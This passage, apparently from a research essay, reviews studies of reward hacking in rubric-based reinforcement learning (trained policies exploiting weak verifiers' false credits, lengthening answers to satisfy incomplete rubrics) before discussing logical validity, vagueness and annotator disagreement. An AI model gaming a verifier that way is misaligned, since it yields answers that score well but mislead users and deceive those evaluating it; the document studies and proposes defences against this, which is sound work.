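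A judge of arguments therefore needs to be most accurate about the arguments it rates highly. It has to rank good arguments correctly as well as reject weak ones, since a well-trained policy should produce more good arguments.

### Credit for criteria that weren't met

Rubrics might resist over-optimisation better than preferences, because the verifier has to answer specific questions instead of giving a general impression. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well they hold up:

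1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own yes/no rubric.
2. In each subject they ran the training twice, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).
3. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics. The panel's grades played no part in training.
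4. The researchers looked at criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a credit as false if all three panel members rejected it.

| Verifier | Agreement with the panel before training (medical, science) | False share of new credits, medical | False share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 83%, 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
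| Strong | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, but by the end of training about two thirds of the new credits it gave were false. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar increase in false credits.

HealthBench, an outside test, showed the same difference between the two medical runs. With the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

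On a separate set of answers that human experts had graded, the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its "false" credits may be the panel's mistakes. This matters much less for the weak verifier, which matched the experts less well and whose false credits grew during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the false credits into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the verifier treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the exact claim. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions in each group were nearly the same.

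The second group is especially worrying for validity, because a verifier that fills in unstated premises, like the generous rater of the policing argument, will mark invalid arguments as valid. Filling in gaps may be harmless when marking a medical answer, since the reader can often fill them too, but a verifier judging validity is supposed to detect them.

### Criteria met, but worse answers

A verifier can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final model from the strong-verifier medical run with the starting model. Three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they worked without it.

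Without the rubric, the judges scored answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall score fell by 1.02, and its answers became nearly three times as long.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a safety warning, and only 3.6% to checks that the answer's claims were correct. It's much easier to list facts an answer should mention than every way it could mislead, so rubrics tend to reward adding material.

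But the judges without the rubric may have been measuring something else, because their instructions were in effect a different rubric, which penalised the length that the first one had encouraged. The instructions described five dimensions, including conciseness, so these judges weren't giving an unguided overall impression. The instructions also told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

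The data on false claims partly support this reading. For a given prompt, versions of the policy that met more of the "should contain" criteria also made more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that was incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). The longer answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims, and whether that makes an answer worse depends partly on what the reader wants.

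Both readings are probably partly right. A patient could reasonably prefer a longer answer, but would have little reason to prefer one with more false medical claims and more irrelevant material. The comparison relied on models, so it would help to have doctors choose between the two sets of answers without seeing either set of instructions.

A single bad step can be enough to invalidate an argument, so the number of errors matters more than the share of steps that are wrong. A rubric that rewards covering more considerations without checking each inference would therefore be particularly risky.

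### Rubrics for telling good answers apart

Mistakes about highly rated answers do the most damage, so Zhang and colleagues tried to make rubrics more accurate for those answers. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The researchers use it to score a pool of answers from strong models, then give GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers and ask it to revise the rubric so that it separates them. They then score the pool again with the revised rubric and repeat the process.

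In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot and got the same score. The revised rubric added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer met it.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts with different rewards. The win rate below is against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model:

| Reward used in training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
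| None (starting model) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised with one pair of very good answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised with four varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |
| Preference-based, pairs from the starting model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Preference-based, with pairs from a stronger model added | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The plain rubric had a lower win rate than either preference-based reward model, and the rubric revised four times had a higher win rate than both. So the quality of the rubric mattered more than the choice between rubrics and preferences. Revision also delayed over-optimisation. The win rate began to fall quickly after about 60 training steps with the initial rubric or one revised only once, but did not begin to fall until roughly 160 steps with the best rubrics.

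GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the preferences and judged which responses won, so the win rates may partly reflect its own biases. HealthBench is a better check, though it uses rubrics too. The comparison was also uneven, because the best rubrics drew on answers from sixteen leading models, while the preference-based reward models learned from at most two sources.

The revised rubrics were still far from accurate. On pairs of good answers, they agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as wrong. A developer could use the same method for validity by comparing a valid argument with one that has a subtle gap, but it would work only if the model revising the rubric noticed the gap.

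### Changing the rubric during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the rubric as written but randomly ignore some of its criteria at each training step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A habit that satisfies only one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is ignored.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and much more expensive judge, scored outputs on separate test prompts every 20 steps. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

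Averages over steps 400 to 600, for the 8-billion-parameter model, were:

| | Stronger judge's score | Gap between the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medical, about half the criteria dropped | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science, full rubric | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout helped, especially in science, but large gaps remained. In medicine, the best score during training was similar with and without dropout (31.5% and 31.2%), so the main benefit was a slower decline afterwards. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Nearly all these results come from single training runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

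Rubrics often repeat the same requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

Both judges grade with the same rubric, so the gap between their scores measures credit given wrongly, not criteria missing from the rubric. Randomly dropping criteria can't add one that the rubric never had. It also works badly for validity, because a lively but invalid argument could win whenever the validity criterion was dropped. A developer could always keep that criterion, but it would then be a fixed target again.

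Developers could also stop training at the peak if they knew when it came. Mahmoud and colleagues estimate this without a stronger judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it wouldn't reveal that the rubric was incomplete.

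*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defects in rubrics before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit them. The same approach could test a validity verifier, for example one with a known bias toward confident wording.

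### Validity as a component or a condition

Even a perfect verifier would be a poor reward if it checked only validity, because a model could be rewarded for arguments that are valid but useless. The model could repeat a premise as its conclusion, as in "Crime has fallen, so crime has fallen". It could hedge its conclusion until it follows, as in "so crime has done what it would do if the policy worked". Or it could add a premise that assumes everything in dispute.

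Developers therefore need to reward other qualities as well, such as plausible premises and a conclusion that answers the question. Let V be 1 if the verifier calls an argument valid and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q be a score from 0 to 1 for everything else. Validity can be one component of the reward, with weight w, or a condition for getting any reward:

component: R = w·V + (1 − w)·Q
condition: R = V·Q

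A valid but plain argument might have Q = 0.5, and an invalid but attractive one Q = 0.9. If validity has a weight of 0.25 in the score and Q has the other 0.75, the valid argument gets 0.625 and the invalid one gets 0.675. The invalid argument scores higher whenever the weight on validity is below about 0.29. If validity is instead a condition for getting any score, the valid argument gets 0.5 and the invalid one gets 0.

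A component with a low weight may also have little effect on what the policy learns. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, correctness checks had 3.6% of the weight, and the policy's pass rate on them rose only from 36% to 39%. The share of safety-warning criteria it met rose from 26% to 60%. The weight may not fully explain this difference, because adding warnings is also easier than avoiding errors.

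Making validity a condition avoids trading it for style, but it has costs of its own:

- **It gives the policy more to gain from verifier errors.** If the verifier wrongly accepts the attractive argument, its reward rises by 0.25 when validity is a component and by 0.9 when it is a condition.
- **It can leave the policy with nothing to learn from.** If only 2% of the starting model's arguments are valid, all sixteen answers to a prompt will be invalid 72% of the time. With an accurate verifier they all get 0, so training can't tell which were better.
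- **It punishes long arguments.** The more steps a valid argument has, the more chances the verifier has to reject it by mistake.
- **It excludes good arguments that don't claim to be valid.** A developer could instead require that no step claims more than its premises support, but raters would disagree more about that.

Validity works best as a condition when the task calls for strict proof, the verifier is very reliable and the policy already writes valid arguments fairly often. Otherwise, it may be safer to start with validity as a heavily weighted component and make it a condition later. This advice rests on the arithmetic above, not on experiments. Zhang and colleagues used a plain weighted average, which they say isn't the best way to combine criteria, and they leave the question to future work.

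### Training on arguments themselves

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a policy against a judge of conceptual arguments like the LMCA judge, though unpublished work could easily exist. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes this as the natural next step and predicts that reward hacking will be a major challenge. Cooper and colleagues already have models write new critiques, which a judge scores using the rubric and rated examples, but they use the scores for evaluation.

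The closest published experiment is about moral dilemmas. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to argue about conflicts of duty from classic novels:

1. A larger model extracted the dilemmas and expressed each one in logical form. A program then confirmed that either duty could be fulfilled but not both. This ruled out easy compromises, and 156 of 185 dilemmas passed.
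2. For each dilemma, the policy wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism.
3. The same model compared every pair of arguments for overall quality, in both orders. If the order changed its choice, the comparison counted as a tie.
4. Arguments that won more comparisons earned higher rewards, with a penalty for length.

This reward is preference-based, though the judge's instructions listed fifteen dimensions of argument quality. Before training, the judge seemed reasonably accurate. It picked the argument people had rated higher in 78.5% of the pairs where it chose the same argument in both orders.

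Training made words such as "must" and "should" much more common in the arguments, and the reward favoured these words more than any other feature the researchers measured. The arguments also contained fewer concessions. On separate ambiguous dilemmas, the policy's verdict changed with the order of the options in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%.

The trained model's moral judgement didn't improve. It sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5% against 5.2%). On a test of matching fables to their morals, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. These results show that rewarding arguments for quality can make a model more decisive without improving its judgements. They don't show whether the arguments became less logically valid, because De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues use "validity" to mean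 resistance to a user's framing and agreement with a reference moral.

*RebuttalAgent (2026)* describes a model that learns to write replies to peer reviewers and judges its own work. Part of the model's reward discourages generic, templated replies, partly to guard against reward hacking, but a reply can be persuasive and still make a bad argument.

An experiment with the LMCA judge would need new expert ratings of the arguments the policy learned to write. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) develops training methods for subjects where experts can judge only a small number of outputs. At the LMCA raters' usual pace of 5 to 15 minutes per text, one expert would need about 8 to 25 hours to check 100 of the highest-scoring arguments. Experts could repeat this check a few times during training to see whether their scores were still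 rising along with the judge's.

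## Whether rubric criteria have an objective answer

Asking experts to recheck a judge's scores makes sense only if the experts can be right or wrong. If two experts score an argument differently and no fact determines which score is correct, a verifier can match one of them, but it can't be accurate. Whether such a fact exists probably depends on the criterion. Whether a conclusion follows seems much more likely to have an objective answer than whether an example is intuitive, and a rubric for arguments may include both criteria.

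### Validity as a matter of form

Strict validity is the best candidate for a criterion with an objective answer. The standard account of it goes back to a paper on logical consequence that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. In outline, it works like this:

1. Keep the logical words, such as "all", "not" and "if", and replace the other terms with letters. "All whales are mammals; Moby is a whale; so Moby is a mammal" becomes "All F are G; m is F; so m is G".
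2. Let F and G stand for any sets of things, and m for any single thing. A choice that makes a sentence true is a model of that sentence.
3. The conclusion follows if every model of the premises is also a model of the conclusion.

If everything in F is also in G, and m is in F, then m is in G. This holds whatever the letters stand for, so the argument's validity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the subject. The argument can be written in first-order logic. Gödel proved in 1930 that every valid first-order argument has a finite proof, and a program can check such a proof line by line. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide for every first-order argument whether it is valid. Whether a first-order argument is valid therefore has an objective answer, even though no general method can find it in every case.

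Tarski's account is narrower than the definition of validity used so far, which requires only that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. "The flag is red all over, so it isn't green all over" meets that definition. But its form is "f is R, so f isn't G", which fails if R means "red" and G means "made of cloth". A rubric's author has to decide whether such arguments count as valid. Tarski doubted there was an objective way to separate logical words from the rest. If there isn't, formal validity depends on which words we treat as logical. Once we have chosen those words, though, whether an argument is formally valid no longer depends on us.

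### Unstated premises and ambiguous sentences

People rarely state all their premises. *Explanation of Principles*, a text on fallacies, gives the example "Socrates is mortal, since all men are mortal."

As written, the argument is invalid. In a world that contains only an indestructible statue called Socrates, the premise "all men are mortal" is true because there are no men to be exceptions, but the conclusion that Socrates is mortal is false. Adding the premise "Socrates is a man" rules out this counterexample and any other, because any man in a world where all men are mortal must be mortal.

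According to *Explanation of Principles*, nobody would accuse the speaker of reasoning badly, because the missing premise was too obvious to state. That seems fair, but it means two raters can disagree about whether the argument is valid without either misjudging an inference, because one is judging the words and the other what the speaker meant. Both questions have answers, and a rubric can specify which one raters should answer.

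*Explanation of Principles* goes further and treats all fallacious reasoning as formally valid reasoning from a mistaken premise. On this approach, even the policing argument is valid, with its mistake in an unstated premise. This is consistent, but it would make a validity criterion useless, because every argument would meet it. The three-level draft rubric avoids this by limiting which premises raters may add, though raters still need judgement to apply the limit.

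Raters also have to make this kind of judgement when they translate a sentence into a formal language. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk." An argument from this sentence to the conclusion that some bird can talk is valid if "that can talk" describes the bird, and invalid if it describes the cage. As with Aunt Dahlia's argument, a rater can't use a proof checker to choose the translation. The choice is easy here because cages don't talk, but in a philosophical essay raters may disagree mainly about how to translate the sentences.

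### More than one logic

Raters who agree on the premises and their meaning could still use different logics. Beall and Restall, in *Logical Pluralism* (2006), start from a general definition: an argument is valid if the conclusion is true in every case where the premises are true. They argue that there are several good ways to say what a "case" is:

- If cases are complete and consistent, like Tarski's models, the result is classical logic.
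- If cases are stages in a mathematical construction, where some claims are still unproved, the result is intuitionistic logic.
- If cases can be incomplete or contradictory, like a file of conflicting reports, the result is a relevant logic.

Take the argument "The inspector signed the form or lost it. She didn't sign it. So she lost it." Now imagine a contradictory file, according to which she both signed the form and didn't sign it, and which doesn't mention her losing it. Both premises are true in this case. "Signed or lost" is true because she signed, and "didn't sign" is true as well. The conclusion isn't true, so the argument is invalid if such cases count. The logics compare as follows:

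| Argument | Classical | Intuitionistic | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the bridge is safe, she signed. The bridge is safe. So she signed. | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| She signed the form or lost it. She didn't sign it. So she lost it. | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| It is false that the equation has no solution. So it has a solution. | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| If the policy works, crime will fall. Crime has fallen. So the policy works. | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

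Beall and Restall think that each of these logics describes an objective relation between premises and conclusions, and that the word "valid" doesn't single out one of them. Their opponents, called monists, think that only one logic correctly describes what follows from what. A rubric's author doesn't need to settle this. An instruction to use classical logic would remove the disagreement, and hardly any annotator of ordinary arguments would object to it. The policing argument is invalid in all three logics, so pluralism doesn't help anyone defend it.

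### Whether invalidity is harder to show

Gerald Massey argued in "The Fallacy behind Fallacies" (1981) that formal logic can show that an argument is valid but not that it is invalid. An argument is valid if it has at least one valid form, so we can show that it's valid by finding one. To show that it's invalid, we would have to rule out every form it could have, including forms in logics that nobody has invented yet.

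Finding one invalid form isn't enough. The simplest kind of formal logic treats whole sentences as units, so in that logic the argument about Moby has the form "P; Q; so R". That form is invalid, but the argument is valid, as a more detailed analysis shows. Even a well-known pattern of bad reasoning can mislead. Consider:

"If somebody voted, everybody voted. Everybody voted. So somebody voted."

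This argument has the same pattern as the policing argument ("if P then Q; Q; so P"). But it's valid as long as at least one person exists, because the second premise alone then guarantees the conclusion. A verifier that had learned to reject the pattern would wrongly reject this argument.

Massey made one exception for arguments with true premises and a false conclusion, which are plainly invalid. As *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* explains, he used the asymmetry to attack theories of fallacies, because a critic would have to show that an argument wasn't formally valid before showing that it was a fallacy.

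Finocchiaro, in *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments*, denies that there is an asymmetry between judging an argument valid and judging it invalid. He thinks people can justify either verdict to a greater or lesser degree, using arguments that aren't formally valid themselves. For example, to show that the argument about Socrates is valid, someone has to argue that the speaker meant to include the missing premise, which no formal proof can establish. To show that the policing argument is invalid, someone has to argue that the author wasn't relying on a premise that would make it valid.

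Finocchiaro's reply seems right for arguments in ordinary language. Once raters agree on what an argument means, a rater who thinks it's valid can offer a derivation, and one who thinks it's invalid can describe a possible situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Other raters can then check the derivation or the counterexample.

Raters can miss inferences, and they can also fail to think of alternative scenarios. *X-PARADE* (2023) asked annotators which parts of a paragraph a reader could infer from a paragraph in another language. Some annotators found inferences that others seem to have missed, so the study counts a passage as inferable if somebody has a reason to infer it. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that annotators disagreed because it was hard to imagine a different scenario.

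Majority voting is therefore a poor way to decide validity. If nine raters call an argument valid and the tenth describes a genuine counterexample, the argument is invalid. It would be better to show the other nine the counterexample and ask them again.

### Where one level ends and the next begins

An argument's strength, unlike its validity, comes in degrees, so a rubric for strength has to use phrases like "substantially weakens". It's hard to say where such phrases stop applying.

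Suppose 100 cities tried a policing policy, and 100 critiques dispute the claim that it reduces crime. Critique 1 cites one city where the policy failed, critique 2 cites two, and so on up to critique 100. Critique 1 doesn't substantially weaken the claim, but critique 100 does. It also seems that one more city could never make the difference. But if it never could, then critique 2 doesn't substantially weaken the claim either, nor does critique 3, and so on up to critique 100. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox.

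Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), accepts that one city does make the difference. Perhaps critique 37 substantially weakens the claim and critique 36 doesn't. But nobody can know where the boundary is, because it depends on how people use the word "substantially", in ways too complicated to trace. If usage had been slightly different, the boundary would have been at 38, and someone who guessed 37 would still have guessed 37 and been wrong. So even a correct guess isn't knowledge. This view has the advantage of keeping classical logic, since each critique either substantially weakens the claim or doesn't.

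Many philosophers find it hard to believe that our loose use of a word could fix such an exact boundary. Supervaluationists hold instead that the word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. Suppose the acceptable cut-offs run from 25 cities to 60. Critique 80 substantially weakens the claim on all of these cut-offs, so it's true that it substantially weakens the claim. Critique 40 does so on some cut-offs but not on others, so it's neither true nor false that it substantially weakens the claim.

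Suppose twelve raters put critique 40 in the level "substantially weakens" and eight put it in the level below. On Williamson's view, one group is wrong, though nobody was careless and no amount of training would show which, while on the supervaluationist view neither group is wrong. If a verifier outputs 0.6 for this critique, on Williamson's view that could be read as the probability that the critique belongs in the higher level. For a supervaluationist, it can only be a prediction of how raters will vote, because there is no fact about which of the two levels the critique belongs in.

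Which view is correct makes little practical difference, because an adjudicator cannot establish under either view that one group was right. It would therefore be a mistake to keep only the majority's label or to penalise a verifier for choosing the other level. If raters split over critique 2 or critique 98, however, both views imply that some of them have made an error.

The LMCA rubric ties a critique's strength to a loss of confidence, but this doesn't fully settle whether strength has an objective answer. When a critique relies on an analogy, philosophers disagree about whether there is exactly one reasonable response. If there is a range of reasonable responses, strength scores of 0.4 and 0.6 could both be right while 0.05 is wrong.

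### Criteria that rest on intuition

According to the LMCA rubric, some claims in a critique "may be inherently subjective", in which case the correctness score will be somewhat subjective too. The critique about people without legs is a good example, because it relies on an intuition about who counts as unfree. Cooper and colleagues report that the four raters disagreed about its strength and also about how much of it was true, with correctness scores of 0.34, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95.

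Perhaps none of the raters made a mistake. Max Kölbel's "Faultless Disagreement" (2004) discusses cases in which two people hold opposite beliefs and neither is at fault. The usual examples are about taste. Suppose Ana thinks olives are delicious and Ben thinks they aren't. If "delicious" just meant "delicious to me", Ana and Ben wouldn't disagree, since Ana can accept that Ben dislikes olives. Kölbel proposes that the same claim can be true relative to Ana's perspective and false relative to Ben's. On his view, people make a mistake only if they believe something that is false relative to their own perspective.

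In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), John MacFarlane develops the related view that the truth of such a claim depends on who is assessing it. Ana assesses Ben's belief by her own tastes and finds it inaccurate, and Ben does the same with hers. They really disagree, because nobody can assess both beliefs as accurate. On MacFarlane's view, the disagreement is faultless only in the sense that neither person has reasoned badly or believed something without good grounds, since each still has to regard the other's belief as inaccurate.

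If calling something intuitive is like calling olives tasty, the raters who gave 0.34 and 0.95 could disagree without either being mistaken. The four scores average about 0.78, which none of the raters would endorse. A distributional reward model could record the spread of scores, but developers would still have to decide whose perspective to reward.

Critics of this view can reply that people give reasons for their views about freedom and sometimes abandon an intuition after noticing that it depends on an irrelevant detail, whereas nobody gives up a taste for olives because of a counterexample. Someone who believes in objective moral facts will say that one of the raters misjudged the case, even if we can't tell which. The four scores don't help us decide between these explanations.

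Developers can avoid some of the problem by splitting the question. They could ask, "If a reader shares this intuition, how much of the position does the critique refute?" and separately, "Do you share it?" A rater who doesn't share the intuition can still see that the critique would refute much of the position for someone who does. But a critique based on an absurd intuition could get full marks on the first question, so developers would still have to use the answers to the second somehow.

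### Facts created by the rubric

Perhaps a rubric's criteria can have objective answers without relying on facts independent of the rubric. People invented the rules of chess, but those rules objectively settle whether a move is legal. A rubric's author can likewise settle what score a text deserves by stipulating it.

Some rules in the LMCA rubric clearly work like this. If a critique is so unclear that raters can't judge how likely any part of it is to be true, its correctness is 0.5. That score is right only because of the rule, since gibberish isn't half true in any ordinary sense. Another rule gives a critique with a correctness of 0 a strength of 0. A rater who gives other scores in these cases has made a mistake, whatever their philosophical views.

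If a rubric stipulates how to score a criterion, a verifier has a definite answer to check against, even if there was no fact about the right score before. But a score that is correct by stipulation may not measure anything worth rewarding. For example, a rubric that gave one point per semicolon would have an objective answer for every text.

A more basic objection is that people need judgement to apply rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that the rule doesn't settle borderline cases like these, so a judge has to choose.

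The LMCA rubric has similar borderline cases. A critique that says only that the position doesn't justify its claims should generally get a strength of 0. If the critique identifies a particular unjustified claim but doesn't explain the problem, its strength should still be low, unless the claim is "obviously suspect". The claim that every voter always votes tactically is obviously suspect and the claim that some voters do is not, but two raters who understand the rule equally well could disagree about the claim that most voters do. The rubric could define "obviously suspect" as "most informed readers would doubt it", but "informed" and "doubt" have borderline cases too. Adding examples would also leave borderline cases, because raters must judge which example a new case most resembles.

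Ronald Dworkin argued against Hart that even hard cases have a right answer. He thought the law includes principles as well as rules, and that the right decision follows from the best justification of the legal system as a whole. One of his examples was an 1889 New York case about a man who had murdered his grandfather and stood to inherit under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

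Raters can sometimes use a rubric's purpose to decide cases its rules don't cover. For example, strength times centrality is meant to measure the total damage to a position. The rules for strength don't cover a critique that makes the same good objection three times in different words. But repeating an objection doesn't weaken the position any further, so it shouldn't raise the score.

The purpose is less helpful with "obviously suspect". One rater may think a critic weakens a position just by pointing to a doubtful claim, while another may think the critic must also give a reason. Dworkin expected ties to be rare in a developed legal system, where judges have many statutes and past decisions to draw on. A rubric a few pages long gives raters far less to work with, so ties should be more common. Developers could publish a record of how raters settled earlier disputes, which raters could use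 as judges use precedents.

### Split verdicts on what follows

If "does this follow?" always has an answer, we might expect people to disagree about it only through carelessness. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another:

1. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets. No sentence had more than 20 words.
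2. They showed each pair to 50 crowd workers. The workers assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider from −50 (the second is definitely false) to 50 (the second is definitely true), with 0 for pairs where the first sentence didn't settle the matter.
3. They removed unreliable workers and those with too few usable answers, and adjusted for people's different ways of using the slider. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each.
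4. For each pair, they set aside ten judgements and described the rest in two ways, with a single bell curve and with a mixture of several. They then checked which description better predicted the ten judgements they had set aside.

If people were making random errors around one true answer, a single bell curve should be enough to describe their judgements. It was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them, a second group of answers made up more than a fifth of the total. Where a single curve and a mixture of curves gave different descriptions, the mixture usually predicted the remaining judgements better. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and whether a person who "confesses that" something happened must be telling the truth.

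Pavlick and Kwiatkowski examined whether people disagree because single sentences leave out too much, so that each person fills in the gaps differently. They collected judgements about single words, whole sentences and full paragraphs, and found that the average variance rose with the amount of context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the increase, but tired people should give scattered answers, not answers in two separate groups. The advantage of the mixture also grew, from 0.11 for words to about 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs. The researchers treat this part of the study as exploratory.

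These results leave open whether strict validity has an objective answer. Participants received short instructions and examples, then judged how likely the second sentence was. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately avoided a strict definition because they wanted to study everyday inferences. Someone who thinks swatting is usually forceful might move the slider to the right, while someone who wants certainty might leave it in the middle, and both could agree that the inference isn't strictly valid. The study still shows that a single majority label or average can hide a second answer that many people would give again.

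A model trained on single labels may not learn about that second answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared human judgements with the probabilities from BERT, then a leading language model, on pairs where BERT's top answer matched the majority's. The mismatch was 0.37, whereas it would have averaged 0.03 if people's answers had followed BERT's probabilities. A verifier's 70% confidence in a verdict may therefore be a poor guide to how many people would agree with it.

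*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) later collected even more labels, 100 for each of about 3,000 items, mostly ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The disagreement generally remained. The paper treats disagreement as a property of the population rather than a flaw in the data collection. Additional labels give a more precise measure of the disagreement but don't explain why annotators disagree.

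Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that researchers should stop treating such splits as a nuisance. She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. She distinguishes variation from errors such as slips of attention, and urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels instead of only the majority's.

Plank's view is convincing for a question like "is this comment toxic?" but fits strict validity less well. Once raters have agreed on a reading of the argument and a logic, "valid" and "invalid" can't both be correct, so "disagreement" is the right word. Her advice to publish individual labels is still good on any of these views, because a lone dissenting annotator might have found a counterexample.

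### Separating mistakes from other causes

Researchers can find out how many split verdicts are mistakes by asking annotators to explain their answers and review them later. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this with four annotators and 500 items from the 2020 collection. The annotators could give more than one label per item and wrote a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

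On 188 of the 500 items (37.6%), at least one annotator later rejected an explanation they had written. In one example, annotators read that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, then judged the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because 5 cents isn't $5. On rereading, the annotator correctly rejected that explanation, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. But two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a majority vote among those three would again have given the wrong answer.

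Krippendorff's alpha also rose:

| Labels included | Alpha | Average number of different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose authors still accepted them | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The rise to 0.69 is partly a result of the method, because the researchers removed the labels that most annotators rejected before measuring how well the rest agreed. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence that some of the original disagreement was error, although annotators may have changed their minds because they saw the other explanations. The researchers also chose contentious items, so mistakes may be less common elsewhere. Still, the study shows that error can explain a large part of the disagreement without explaining all of it.

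Chew and colleagues analysed the same data to see whether the annotators seemed to share one standard or to have their own. They modelled the probability that a judge accepts an explanation, with separate effects for the item, the judge, the explanation's author, and the pairing of author and judge. Most of the variation should come from the items if annotators share a standard and some items are hard, but from the judges, the authors and their pairings if annotators have different standards.

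The variance was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.02 for authors and 0.23 for pairings. A typical judge accepted a typical explanation about 90% of the time. On the model's scale, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept it about 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept it about 97% of the time.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a shared one. This conclusion seems too strong. They say that if truths were individual, the variances for authors and pairings would be much larger than the variance for items, but here they were much smaller. Only the variance for judges was larger, and that could be because strict and lenient judges have different thresholds for the vague phrase "makes sense". There were also only four annotators. Chew and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that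 there are several truths. Annotators might agree because they share a bad habit, such as relying on words that appear in both sentences, or disagree because some know more than others.

Their results also suggest that ambiguity matters. On items classed as ambiguous, annotators' odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times higher, but their odds of later rejecting their own answers were about a third lower. The researchers classed items as ambiguous partly by looking at the annotations, so the link with consensus is somewhat circular. But annotators stood by their answers more often on these items, which fits the idea that they had read the sentences differently and judged their own readings correctly.

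*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes writing out the possible readings of an ambiguous text and judging each one separately. In the talking bird example, annotators would judge one argument in which the bird talks and another in which the cage does. If they then agreed about each version, their original disagreement would have been about what the text meant, and the question of validity would have an answer for each reading. If they still disagreed, ambiguity couldn't be the only cause.

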